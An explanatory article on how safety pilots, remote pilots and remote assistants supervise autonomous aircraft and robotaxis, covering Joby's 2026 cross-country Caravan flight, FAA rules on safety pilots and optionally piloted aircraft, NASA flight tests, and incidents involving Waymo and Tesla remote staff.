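# Safety pilots and remote pilots: who supervises an autonomous aircraft or vehicle, and how control passes between them

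## Background: the people around an autonomous aircraft

An autonomous aircraft can taxi, take off, navigate and land without a person commanding each step. Companies are still testing most of these aircraft, and two people usually supervise each test flight. A safety pilot sits in the cockpit, lets the aircraft fly itself and can take over at once if something goes wrong. A remote pilot sends the aircraft instructions by radio or satellite from a distant station. In a self-driving car under test, a safety driver behind the wheel fills the safety pilot's role, and staff in a distant centre answer the car's requests for guidance. Some remotely controlled ships carry sailors who can take over from the people ashore.

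Joby Aviation, a Californian company best known for its electric air taxi, tried this arrangement in September 2026. It flew a converted Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop that usually carries cargo or a few passengers, from California to the coast of North Carolina. The company's press release, *Joby Completes First-Ever Fully Autonomous Flight Across the United States* (2026), reports that the aircraft flew 3,199 miles with no control inputs from the safety pilot. People at Joby's autonomy headquarters in California and at Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina supervised it from up to 2,323 miles away. These are the company's own figures, and trade reporters such as Ryan (2026), in *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast*, took them from the release.

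### The crossing from start to finish

The aircraft, which Joby calls the J208, began the crossing in California on 8 September and finished it in North Carolina on 16 September, according to *Autonomous plane lands in Utah on coast-to-coast journey* (Weaver, 2026). It stopped in Phoenix, in Fort Worth and at Shaw on the way, so it went through every phase of flight at least four times.

Pilots divide a flight into phases because their work changes from one to the next, and moving the controls is only part of that work. *Autonomous aircraft* (Paul and Murphy, 2024) describes the tasks in each phase. Paul and Murphy wrote it for Xwing, which first developed the J208's autonomous system and whose technology Joby acquired in 2024. Before departure, a pilot reads the flight plan and the weather, checks the load and inspects the aircraft. The pilot then taxis from the parking stand to the runway,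 which requires instructions from air traffic control, the service that keeps aircraft apart. After take-off, the pilot flies by hand or sets an autopilot, keeps talking to controllers, changes the plan when necessary and deals with anything that breaks. On the approach, the pilot coordinates the landing with controllers and other pilots. After landing, the pilot taxis in, shuts down the aircraft and fills in the logbook.

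Any of these tasks becomes an autonomous function when a machine performs it without a person commanding each step. The J208's system, Superpilot, combines many such functions. FLYING's *Joby Acquires Autonomous Flight Developer Xwing* lists route planning and "detect and avoid" (spotting other traffic and steering clear of it). Airliner autopilots routinely perform some autonomous functions, such as holding altitude and course and helping with certain landings. TechSpot's *Joby just flew a plane 3,199 miles across the US* (2026) reports that Joby, by contrast, used its system for the entire trip, including the parts on the ground.

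On the crossing, the autonomous system taxied, took off, followed the route and landed. It did this at Phoenix Deer Valley, one of the busiest American airports for light and private aircraft, and Joby says the system had no prior familiarity with the airports. A person, not the system, spoke to air traffic control. In *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026), published while the aircraft was on its way east, Joby Aviation explained that a remote pilot on the ground normally supervises the J208's flight, updates the flight plan and speaks to air traffic control through the aircraft's standard radios.

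Joby Aviation reported that the aircraft rerouted around thunderstorms in real time. Superpilot can plan a route, but a remote pilot can also send one to the aircraft, and Joby's wording fits either explanation. This makes it harder to tell how much of the crossing was autonomous.

The safety pilot did not touch the controls throughout. On the way back west, the J208 landed at Salt Lake City on 30 September with a safety pilot aboard to satisfy the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. The company said the safety pilot again made no inputs, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *A plane controlled from California just landed in Utah* (2026).

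### The control station and the control link

A control station is the equipment on the ground from which people monitor or command an aircraft. It can fit in a small trailer at an airport, as it did when a reporter rode in Xwing's Caravan in 2022. AIN's *Human in the Loop* (2022) reports that every adjustment to the planned flight path came from the ground staff in that trailer. The safety pilot on board was there to supervise and to take control only if Superpilot had a problem.

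The person at the station does a pilot's work but may have no means of flying the aircraft by hand. In an advert for a remote pilot for the J208, Joby Aviation asked for a commercial pilot's licence with an instrument rating, the qualification for flying without sight of the ground. The duties include checking the connection to the aircraft before a flight and keeping the flight within its plan and airspace clearances. In the system that Paul and Murphy describe, Superpilot as of March 2024, the supervisor has no stick or rudder pedals. The onboard system keeps the aircraft stable, follows the path and manages the engine, and the supervisor can only tell it what to do next. Urban Air Mobility News has since carried Joby's announcement that a newer version is flying, so the details may have been different on the crossing.

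The control link carries instructions from the station to the aircraft and flight data back. In Xwing's design, it also carries the remote pilot's voice in digital form. Equipment on board converts the voice to an ordinary analogue radio transmission, which controllers receive on the usual frequency. The delay this adds has to stay small, because controllers and pilots take turns on a shared channel. AURA, a company that runs a radio network for uncrewed aircraft, measured the delay on its own link against an industry standard and concluded that the method is viable, but had not yet tested it with a light aircraft and the controllers of a working airport.

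No single kind of link works well across a whole continent. Ground-based radio has little delay and carries a lot of data, but the aircraft must be within range of an antenna, and a mountain can block the signal. Satellites cover far more territory, but they have a longer delay and cost more. Companies therefore combine the two. uAvionix's *Conducting Extended BVLOS Operations in challenging terrain* (2024) describes software that manages a mobile phone network, a dedicated radio and a satellite connection as one link. The usual alternatives were to rely on one link at a time or to switch to a backup by hand.

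Sometimes all the links fail together. If they stay down long enough that the aircraft must act without its remote pilot, this is called a lost link. Superpilot then follows a lost-link plan, which may be to continue along the route or divert to another airport. Equipment at the station alerts the remote supervisor, who can still reach air traffic control by other means. Until a link is restored, the only person who can change what the aircraft does is the safety pilot, if there is one.

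Xwing's communications system can also transfer responsibility for the link from one supervisor to another, either within one room or between distant sites. The crossing almost certainly involved a transfer between sites. The Salt Lake Tribune places Joby's ground facility in Concord, California, where the crossing began. Shaw is a little over 2,320 miles from Concord in a straight line, almost exactly Joby's maximum, and the airport where the crossing ended is about 2,500 miles from Concord. If that maximum is right, the team in California cannot have supervised the last landing, so somebody at Shaw must have done so. Joby does not appear to have published when or how the transfer took place.

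### Control, supervision and command

Press accounts of these flights differ on a point that ought to be simple, namely whether anybody was flying. TechSpot's headline had the Caravan crossing the country with no pilot at the controls. A fortnight later the Salt Lake Tribune had a pilot in California "controlling the aircraft". FlightGlobal had earlier described one of Xwing's cargo flights for the Air Force as "pilotless", and a few lines further on mentioned the safety pilot on board. None of this is exactly false. The trouble is that everyday words such as "flying" and "pilot" cover three separate things:

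- **Control** is a matter of whose commands move the aircraft.
- **Supervision** is a matter of who watches and may step in.
- **Command** is a matter of who is finally responsible. Aviation law gives this responsibility to one person on each flight, the pilot in command.

In an ordinary single-pilot light aircraft, all three belong to the pilot and nobody needs to distinguish them, but on the J208 they do not all belong to one person.

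The machine was mostly in control, working the rudder, throttle and other controls. But a remote pilot who sends a new route also turns the aircraft, though more slowly and less directly than a pilot moving the yoke. This is why the newspaper could write "controlling" where Joby speaks of supervising. Joby's best-known figure, zero control inputs, covers only the cockpit, so it doesn't show how many instructions, if any, the remote pilot sent during the flight across the country.

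Two people shared the supervision. The remote pilot had data from the link and spoke with air traffic control, while the safety pilot could see out of the windows, feel the aircraft move and reach a set of controls. In July 2025 Joby divided supervision the same way over a greater distance, when its Caravan flew around Hawaii supervised from a ground station in Guam. Clouse (2025), in *Autonomous aircraft capabilities showcased by AFWERX, Joby at Department-Level Exercise*, reports for the US Air Force that a safety pilot was aboard every flight to monitor the system and intervene if necessary, and that no flight needed manual inputs.

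In the J208's normal operation, according to Joby Aviation, the remote pilot is the pilot in command, though a layman would expect command to lie with the pilot aboard. If the crossing followed that model, the software had control and a remote pilot on the ground had command, possibly without a stick to fly the aircraft. The safety pilot had a stick and could step in most quickly, but would not have been responsible for the flight as pilot in command.

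The technology does not require that choice. AVweb's *Pilots On Board To Develop Pilotless Technology* describes an earlier phase of Xwing's programme in which human pilots acted as pilot in command and handled communication with air traffic control, apparently from the cockpit. The pilot in command has since moved to the ground, though the safety pilot remains on board. Other flights are both flown and commanded from the ground. In April 2023, four Air Force pilots flew one of Joby's electric aircraft by remote control in California, and *Air Force pilots reach new program milestones* (Tresslar, 2023) reports that they also took on the responsibilities of pilot in command.

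A rival company, Reliable Robotics, has flown the Caravan both with and without a safety pilot. In one test that NASA reported, a remote pilot directed the flight from a control centre more than 50 miles away while a safety pilot sat aboard. AviationPros' *Reliable Robotics flies large cargo aircraft with no one on board* describes a flight that a remote pilot again supervised from 50 miles away. The cockpit was empty, so any human intervention had to travel over the link.

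Joby has only partly disclosed how it divided the work between its two people during the crossing. The company described the J208's operation in general terms, not leg by leg. It wrote that a "monitoring pilot" is aboard "for select operations", but did not explain which operations or whether that person ever takes over command. It also does not seem to have published what the safety pilot was watching for, when that pilot was supposed to act, or what the aircraft would have done if the pilot had taken hold of the yoke.

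### What the arrangement leaves to settle

Suppose the remote pilot sends the J208 a new route around a thunderstorm, and the safety pilot can see from the cockpit that it leads into another one. The remote pilot is in command, but the safety pilot is at the yoke. Since there may be no time to discuss it, somebody must have decided beforehand which of them can overrule the other, and engineers must have built that decision into the aircraft.

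A safety pilot may also have little time to take over. After watching an aircraft fly correctly for hours, or for a week, the pilot has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and act. There may be minutes to do this at cruising height, but only a second or two just above a runway. Whether people can reliably respond that quickly depends on human attention as much as on the aircraft.

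When control or supervision passes from one person to another, as it must have done between California and South Carolina, each may believe that the other is now looking after the aircraft, or both may send it instructions.

If the J208 had crashed, investigators and courts would have had to consider the roles of the remote pilot, the safety pilot and Joby. The remote pilot was responsible for the flight but perhaps could not fly the aircraft by hand. The safety pilot could, but was meant to intervene only if something went wrong. Joby developed the system, employed both pilots and decided how to divide the work between them.

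## What a safety pilot is

Safety pilots were at work decades before the J208 flew. Their original job was to keep a lookout for pilots who were practising flying by instruments alone, a skill needed to fly in cloud. Pilots usually practise this in clear weather, wearing a hood or visor that hides everything outside the cockpit. The instruments show height, heading and speed but don't warn of other aircraft, so the safety pilot has to watch for them.

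### From the hood to the ground station

United States law requires this second person under the current *§ 91.109 Flight instruction; Simulated instrument flight and certain flight tests*, published in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A safety pilot must sit in the other control seat and, apart from certain instructors, must hold at least a private pilot certificate for that category and class of aircraft. The safety pilot needs an adequate view ahead and to each side, or an observer on board who can see what the safety pilot can't. The aircraft must normally have two working sets of controls. AVweb's *Safety Pilot Rules* describes the safety pilot as the eyes of the pilot under the hood, but the second set of controls also lets the safety pilot take over the flying.

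The American rule makes an exception for single-engine aeroplanes with only one control wheel, which swings across from one seat to the other. The FAA allows them if the safety pilot judges the flight safe and the other pilot holds at least a private certificate. The safety pilot may have to get the wheel across the cockpit before steering. The British equivalent, the UK CAA's *SERA.3220 Simulated instrument flights*, has no such exception.

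Neither rule specifies which of the two pilots is in command. For an airline pilot's flight test, the American regulation requires the pilot beside the candidate to be fully qualified as pilot in command, but its requirements for a safety pilot are lower, and the safety pilot may well be the less experienced pilot.

Some aircraft owners used to cover parts of the windscreen to stop the trainee from seeing out, which could also block the safety pilot's view. The FAA's *Safety Hazard Associated with Simulated Instrument Flights* (1979), which replaced a 1964 circular on the same hazard, advised against putting anything in the windows that narrows the safety pilot's view.

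Flight researchers also use safety pilots in variable-stability aircraft, where a computer sits between one pilot's controls and the moving surfaces on the wings and tail. Engineers can program the computer to make the aircraft handle like a different type, including one that nobody has built yet. Some of those designs are barely controllable. The test pilot, who can see out normally, flies through the computer, while a safety pilot with conventional controls can disconnect it and recover if the aircraft becomes unmanageable.

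NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia then put the person giving the commands on the ground. *The NASA Langley Research Center's Unmanned Aerial System Surrogate Research Aircraft*, by Howell, Jessup and colleagues, describes the conversion of a Cirrus SR22, a four-seat, single-engine aeroplane. A ground station radioed headings, altitudes, climb rates and speeds to an onboard computer, which passed them to a modified autopilot and a motor on the throttle. A safety pilot and a systems operator were on board. The operator needed the safety pilot's clearance before handing the aircraft to the software, and the safety pilot could overpower or disconnect it.

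Langley wanted to study how uncrewed aircraft could share airspace with ordinary traffic. A real uncrewed aircraft would have needed a special FAA authorisation, and most flew only in restricted ranges or other cleared airspace. With a safety pilot aboard, the SR22 could fly almost anywhere in American airspace without that authorisation. The safety pilot was also useful because the radios were poor. The team wanted a range of 30 to 40 nautical miles, but one set worked reliably only to about 10, and another shared a crowded band with police, fire services and weather broadcasts.

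### The FAA's terms for optionally piloted aircraft

The SR22 was in effect an optionally piloted aircraft, which people can fly either from the cockpit or through a control link. The FAA's policy on such aircraft is Order 8130.34D, *Airworthiness Certification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2017), which its inspectors use when they issue experimental certificates. The order began in 2008 as a policy on unmanned aircraft, and a 2010 revision added optionally piloted aircraft to its title. The FAA lists the 2017 version as active.

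Under this policy the pilot in command of an optionally piloted aircraft always stays on board, even while a ground station has control. Appendix B contains sample limitations that inspectors attach to the certificate. The main ones are:

- The pilot in command must be able to override at once, with normal force on the controls, any system that a remote station or automation can operate.
- The crew may use the remote-control system only above a set height, and must turn it off or disable it below that height.
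- Flights with the system engaged must stay inside an authorised area. Visibility must be at least three statute miles below 10,000 feet and five miles at or above it, unless the FAA has approved flight in cloud.
- At night, the cockpit switches that disconnect the system must be lit, unless they are on the throttle or the main flying controls.
- Only one control station may operate the aircraft at a time, and a station may not operate several such aircraft.

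The applicant proposes and justifies the height limit, which gives the pilot time to recover. After successful tests above that height, the FAA may lower the limit in steps and eventually allow automatic take-offs and landings. Even with a pilot on board, the owner must either accept the FAA's safety evaluation or remove the remote-control equipment.

Appendix B, which does not use the term "safety pilot", gives the power to override to the pilot in command, so the person who can step in fastest is also responsible for the flight. This doesn't fit Joby's account of the J208, in which the remote pilot normally has command. A coast-to-coast route also doesn't look much like the "well-defined flight area" to which the order confines remote control. There are several possible explanations. An owner can certify one aircraft both as optionally piloted and as uncrewed, the FAA can approve deviations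 from its order, and Joby may have been describing how it intends to operate the aircraft rather than every test flight. The aircraft's certificate and operating limitations would settle the question.

### Four conditions

In each of these arrangements somebody or something else does the flying, and the safety pilot makes up for what is missing. That suggests a general definition. A safety pilot is a person who

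1. does not normally fly the aircraft,
2. can perceive danger independently of whatever does fly it,
3. can override it at once, and
4. has no other task that competes with watching it.

Without the condition about not flying, the definition would include airline co-pilots, who have windows, instruments and a full set of controls, and so can notice danger and take over. But the two pilots of an airliner share one job. They commonly take turns flying, and the one who isn't flying works the radio and reads out checklists. A co-pilot who flies every other leg also stays in practice, whereas the J208's safety pilot crossed a continent without touching the controls.

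The role can also start and stop in mid-flight. If the FAA has set a minimum height for using the remote-control system, the pilot of an optionally piloted aircraft takes off by hand. The pilot becomes a safety pilot after engaging the system above that height, and becomes an ordinary pilot again before landing.

Independent perception matters most when the automation has wrong information about its own state. This could happen on Langley's SR22, whose computer changed the climb rate by simulating clicks of an autopilot knob. The computer received no signal confirming which rate the autopilot had selected, so it had to estimate the rate. A person in the cockpit could read the selected rate on the autopilot's front panel, but someone who saw only the computer's estimate would have repeated its errors.

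The ground pilot in proposals for single-pilot airliners is harder to classify. This person would take over from a control station if the pilot aboard became overloaded or fell ill. The aircraft's instruments do not depend on the pilot's health, so a ground pilot could use them to detect some signs of a collapse. But if a sensor were faulty, the ground pilot would see the same false reading as the pilot aboard and could not look out of the window to check it. Any override would also have to travel over the control link. The ground pilot, who may also have other flights to help, is better described as a reserve remote pilot than a safety pilot.

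For uncrewed aircraft with experimental certificates, the FAA uses visual observers, who stand on the ground or fly in a chase aircraft and warn the pilot in command about hazards. Unlike a safety pilot, an observer has no controls, and by the time the pilot has understood the warning and reacted, it may be too late to avoid the hazard. Under the instrument-practice rule, likewise, an observer may add to the safety pilot's view but may not replace the safety pilot.

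A safety pilot or safety driver needs an override that lets them reach safety from the situations in which they are likely to need it. A monitor in the passenger seat of a robotaxi may have a button that stops the car but no steering wheel or pedals. On a quiet street, stopping is nearly always safe, so the monitor can do most of what a safety driver does. On a level crossing, or in front of a lorry on a motorway, stopping may be the worst choice, and the monitor cannot steer out of the way. Aircraft have no exact equivalent because they can't stop in the air. The closest is the SR22's emergency parachute, which lowers the whole aeroplane to the ground. A passenger can deploy it, as Howell and colleagues note, but that does not make the passenger a safety pilot.

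NASA's High Density Vertiplex project shows how a procedure alone can end the safety pilot's role. The project flew small drones at Langley in place of air taxis. *High Density Vertiplex Flight Test Report Advanced Onboard Automation* (McSwain, 2023) describes flights in early 2022 with up to three drones in the air. Remote operators sent commands from a control room over the mobile phone network, while crews in the field prepared the drones and watched over them by eye. Two of the three control links ran directly between the field and the drone. McSwain calls the field crews a safety net. The pilot in command spoke to the remote operators by mobile phone, so they were evidently not in command.

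*Safety Case for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems (sUAS)* (Coldsnow, Glaab and colleagues, 2023) describes how NASA then planned to move command indoors. At first, a safety pilot in the field, with a hand controller, is pilot in command, and a ground station operator helps to monitor the drone. The operator moves to the control room and later takes over command. The safety pilot then either leaves the crew or becomes a "visual pilot", who may take control only while the drone is in sight and must first ask the operator aloud. Asking first presumably prevents two people from flying the drone at the same time. The visual pilot may stand in the same spot with the same controller as before, but is not a safety pilot in the sense used here because they can no longer override immediately.

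The drone flights also show that a safety pilot need not be on board. Someone on the ground who can see the whole flight and has a direct radio link may meet all four conditions. This is less reliable than having a pilot in the cockpit, because trees and buildings can hide the drone and the hand controller needs a working radio signal. McSwain's report includes a map of the places where the hand controller lost its link.

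Safety pilots vary in how free they are from other tasks. In Langley's plan, the one or two people who inspect and maintain a drone on the ground may also act as observer or safety pilot during its flight. This works less well if they have to prepare the next drone while the first is still flying, rather than doing one job after the other, and the plan allowed five drones in the air at once. Xwing's early test pilots also spoke to air traffic control while watching the automation. Joby has moved the radio work to a remote pilot, which lets the person in the cockpit pay more attention to the aircraft.

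### The helicopter tests and the Hawaii exercise

In practice, people use the title "safety pilot" loosely. *Integration of Automated Systems Test Campaign NC-IAS* (Baccheschi, Eng and colleagues, 2024) reports that NASA tested automation on two helicopters between March 2022 and October 2023, working with the manufacturer Sikorsky and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The helicopters were a modified S-76B and a Black Hawk that can fly with or without pilots. In the last flights, over Long Island Sound, software flew them towards each other to test whether it could keep them apart. NASA counted 12 flights, 70 manoeuvres and more than 30 flight hours for each aircraft.

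Each helicopter carried a Sikorsky pilot and a NASA pilot, and NASA's public account calls both of them safety pilots. Rorie and Smith (2024) use the term more precisely in *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr*, applying it to the Sikorsky pilots, who could take full control at any point, while the NASA pilots operated the research systems and judged how well those systems performed.

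Rorie and Smith's description fits the four conditions better. The NASA pilots had displays to study and, NASA reports, wore glasses that recorded how long they spent on their tablets. Of the two who took turns in the S-76B, only one had previously qualified to fly helicopters. The NASA pilots did have a limited override. They could press a button or move the controls to cancel a manoeuvre that the collision-avoidance software had begun by itself. For the Black Hawk, NASA had planned to pair the Sikorsky pilot with either a second Sikorsky pilot or a NASA pilot qualified on that type.

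The team also decided in advance when a test had to end. Even if nobody reacted, the planned paths kept the helicopters at least a tenth of a nautical mile apart laterally and 150 feet apart in height, or two tenths of a mile apart at the same height. Both crews had to break off if they hadn't seen each other by the time they were three quarters of a mile apart, or if the gap wasn't widening when they were a quarter of a mile apart. With limits like these, a safety pilot doesn't have to decide in a few seconds whether an approach that is supposed to look alarming has become dangerous.

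A person on board can also command an autonomous aircraft without being its safety pilot. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and DARPA Fly OPV Black Hawk With Supervised Autonomy* describes an earlier demonstration in which Sikorsky's chief pilot directed the Black Hawk with a tablet while a safety pilot accompanied him. Sikorsky has since flown a Black Hawk with nobody aboard, as its parent company, Lockheed Martin, announced in *Safe, Reliable, and Uninhabited*.

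During Joby's Hawaii exercise of July 2025, the safety pilot was usually more than 3,000 miles from the ground station in Guam. Joby Aviation's *Joby Completes Landmark U.S. Defense Exercise with Autonomous Flight Technology* (2025) gives a total of 7,342 miles in 43.7 hours. The exercise itself took 14 of those hours, over six flights, and the journey to Hawaii and back took the rest. If the journey took equally long each way, that was almost 15 hours in the air in each direction. Joby did not report how many pilots were aboard or whether they took turns, but one person could hardly have watched the system properly for that long.

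Joby Aviation also reports that the aircraft flew under both visual and instrument flight rules. Instrument rules permit flight in cloud, where a safety pilot can see no more outside than the trainee under a hood. The safety pilot can still compare instruments, feel the aircraft move and take the controls, but lacks the clear view that was the original reason for the role. Joby did not mention whether the Caravan flew through cloud. The week without manual inputs that Clouse describes is also little evidence of how well the safety pilot would have coped with a fault.

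### Sharing the aircraft's fate

One argument for keeping the safety pilot on board is that the pilot's own life then depends on catching faults. Watching a machine that nearly always works is dull, and doing it well takes effort that an employer cannot easily measure. A safety pilot on board during an ocean crossing has a stronger reason to make that effort than a remote pilot, who would not be hurt in a crash. The pilot on board also has a stronger reason to refuse to fly in an aircraft that seems unfit.

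The point about refusing a flight is more convincing than the one about staying alert, because a pilot on the ground has time to inspect the aircraft and think. A pilot who wants to pay attention for hours may still be unable to. Airline pilots face the same danger as their passengers, yet they sometimes miss what their instruments show.

A safety pilot on board also has advantages that don't come from sharing the aircraft's fate. The pilot can look out, feel the aircraft move and use controls that don't depend on a radio. A passenger runs the same risk but contributes nothing to safety, while Langley's field pilots could take over the drones despite running almost no risk themselves. If the view and the controls explain the difference between onboard and remote pilots, better sensors and a more reliable link could reduce it without putting the remote pilot in danger.

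Fear could also make a safety pilot take over too soon, which spoils the test and may turn a harmless oddity into an emergency. The helicopter tests offer slight evidence against this. In an earlier simulator study, according to Rorie and Smith, pilots overrode the collision-avoidance software's instructions fairly often, mainly because of nearby terrain or because they thought the other aircraft was still too close. In the real helicopters, where a mistake could have killed them, pilots never overrode the instructions. But the real flights took place over open water on paths with a built-in margin, so the pilots had less reason to override them.

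Shared fate doesn't protect people outside the vehicle, because a safety driver in a heavy car is in little danger from hitting a cyclist and so fear for their own life gives them no particular reason to watch for cyclists. Having a safety pilot on board also puts one more person at risk. This adds little to the total in an air taxi full of passengers, but on a cargo flight over the Pacific, the crew may be the only people a crash would kill.

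## Remote pilots, supervisors and assistants

Jobs on the ground differ mainly in what the person can make the vehicle do. Some people have a stick and throttle, others can set a heading and altitude or send a new route, and some can only respond to requests sent by the vehicle. In general, the less a person commands from moment to moment, the more delay the system can tolerate and the more the vehicle has to do alone.

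### From the stick to a one-word answer

A remote pilot with a stick and throttle may be all that keeps the aircraft steady. The pilot sees the nose drop, pulls back, sees the result and corrects again, perhaps several times a second in rough air. A delay of a few tenths of a second can be enough to make the pilot overcorrect. The pilot keeps pulling because the picture hasn't changed yet, the nose comes up too far, and the next correction overshoots the other way.

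Hovering is especially hard. In the FAA-sponsored study *Recommended FAA Rules for a Generic, Remotely Piloted, Powered-Lift Vehicle*, Martos and Duerksen (2026) note that a hovering aircraft without computer help does not return to its position after a gust. It may even drift away at increasing speed, so the pilot has to correct continuously.

A remote pilot who flies with a stick doesn't always have to balance the aircraft. Martos and Duerksen tested a control system modelled on that of the F-35B, a fighter that can land vertically. In the hover, pushing the stick sideways commands a sideways speed, and the computer keeps the aircraft balanced. A late command therefore delays the aircraft's movement but doesn't destabilize it.

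A remote pilot who sets headings and altitudes, as the ground station did with Langley's SR22, leaves the aircraft to balance itself. The aircraft has to hold the last heading and altitude at a safe speed until the next command arrives. How much delay is tolerable therefore depends on how soon the last command becomes dangerous. NASA has measured this for one common danger, other traffic, in a simulation described in *Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018). The display alerted pilots about 55 seconds before another aircraft would come too close, or about 25 seconds before in more urgent cases. Pilots took 16 or 17 seconds on average to send a new course after the earlier alert, and 9 to 11 seconds after the urgent one. An extra second of delay on the link would have used up little of the remaining time.

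Sending a whole new route, as the J208's remote pilot can, usually allows even more delay. A light aircraft 50 miles from a storm has many minutes to change course. In the meantime the aircraft must fly itself and deal with anything that can't wait, including traffic if nobody on the ground is watching for it. The remote pilot can take two minutes over a route but must answer a controller's radio call sooner than that.

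Someone who only answers yes or no leaves nearly everything else to the vehicle. It has to detect that it needs help, keep itself safe while it waits and decide what to do with the answer. A robotaxi at the kerb can wait minutes for an answer, but an aircraft about to land may have only seconds. Martos and Duerksen recommend that a person with a live view of the landing area approve every landing when the aircraft is about 50 feet up, even if it lands itself, because databases and sensors may miss a hazard. At a descent rate of 500 feet a minute, the aircraft would touch down six seconds later. If no approval comes, it presumably has to break off the landing by itself.

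### Remote driving and remote assistance

For road vehicles, the standard J3016 divides this range into remote driving and remote assistance. J3016 is published by SAE International, an engineering standards body, and is best known for its levels of driving automation. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives "information or advice" to a vehicle driving itself, according to the summary in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

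A remote assistant may answer questions and suggest a path around an obstacle. The suggestion is advice because the vehicle still does the driving and may refuse it. By this test, a remote pilot who has no stick and sends the J208 a new route is closer to an assistant than to a driver. In Joby's normal operation, however, that person is the pilot in command, because aviation law defines the role by who is responsible for the flight, while J3016 defines roles by who performs the driving.

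The distinction also doesn't cover whether anyone monitors the vehicle. A remote supervisor may notice a problem that the vehicle has missed, but an assistant usually hears of a problem only if the vehicle detects it. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, insists in *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* that its agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle. It rejects a comparison with airline dispatchers because they follow a flight from start to finish. Tesla's robotaxis illustrate the weakness of relying on vehicles to request help. One drove into a metal chain across a car park entrance in September 2025, and another did the same eight months later. Published accounts of these crashes do not mention either vehicle requesting help.

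In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs self-driving lorries, replied that its remote specialists cannot drive them. If nobody answers a lorry's request, it carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. Zoox, a robotaxi company, wrote that its vehicles can pull over without a connection to remote staff.

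According to Waymo's letter, agents answer a request within seconds on average, and the car's software keeps it driving or waiting in the meantime. The software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. Waymo has also built a tool that comes close to remote driving as J3016 defines it. If a car is stuck in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move on to the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. The company wrote in February that it had used the tool only in training.

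Tesla does allow remote driving. Its letter calls this a last resort for moving a badly positioned car without waiting for someone to reach it. The remote driver can take control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can then drive at up to 10 mph.

The companies' figures for delay are hard to compare with any safety limit. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies to its letter, found average delays of between 100 and at least 300 milliseconds across the companies, with a worst case of 500. It cites research that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office had written more mildly in its letter that such a delay can reduce driving performance. A car travels about four feet in 300 milliseconds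 at 10 mph and nearly 30 feet at 65 mph.

The 300-millisecond figure is for remote driving, which most of the seven companies say they do not do. The senator's office knew of no research or federal standard that defines a dangerous delay for remote assistance. Tesla, to which the figure applies most directly, did not disclose its delay.

### Errors by robotaxi staff

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers to wait. The car stopped and sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. The NTSB published these facts in a preliminary report in March, when it had not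 yet determined the cause. Five other vehicles, apparently with human drivers, also passed the bus while it was loading.

All seven companies had assured Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The case does show that a vehicle can reject a bad path more easily than a wrong answer about what is in front of it. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is about to enter it, a Waymo car can detect the cyclist and wait, and the company has published a video of a car doing so. In the school bus case, the car sent the question because its software needed help deciding what was there, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

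The senator's office also asked whether a slow connection had given the agent an outdated picture. That seems unlikely if the delay was typical for Waymo. The stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown much the same scene. A poor image or a hurried look would explain the agent's answer better, but the NTSB hasn't reported what the agent could see.

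Remote staff are probably not the main cause of Waymo's trouble with school buses. The company recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the incidents reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) happened after Waymo installed the fix. In November 2026 the agency began to examine whether the fix worked.

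Remote assistants can help after a collision, when speed matters less. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked but hit a schoolchild, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB reports that an agent in Michigan then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo does not expect its agents to prevent collisions, which are over before an agent could respond.

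Tesla's remote drivers have made a different sort of mistake. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes:

- In July 2025 a car would not move forward. A remote driver took over, turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.
- In January 2026 a remote driver took over a stationary car and drove it into a barricade around a construction site at about 9 mph.
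- In May 2026 a remote driver was helping a car out of a dead-end street in Houston when it went on to a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

In the first two cases a safety monitor was in the car and had asked for help. Tesla's own account of the January crash, in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, mentions only scrapes to a wing and a tyre. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by an analyst critical of the company, reports that there had been five cases by late November. In at least four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the remote driver took control.

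Crash reports cover only collisions, so Electrek's remark that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision does not show how often remote driving goes wrong. Tesla does not disclose how many times its staff have driven a car out of trouble without hitting anything. Remote interventions are also a skewed sample of driving, since remote drivers take over only in places the software has already failed to handle.

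Motorhead found no crash with a remote driver in control among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. But those companies do not let their remote staff drive, so the comparison mostly reflects a difference in policy. The comparison also cannot show how often a remote assistant's bad advice contributed to a crash.

The Tesla crashes are still informative because they happened at low speeds, where a delay of a few tenths of a second should matter least. A person in the driving seat might see a kerb, a barricade or a stump by leaning forward, which remote staff can't do. Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, in *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*, describe the same loss for people who control aircraft remotely, and add that the sensor data and camera pictures these people rely on may arrive late or drop out.

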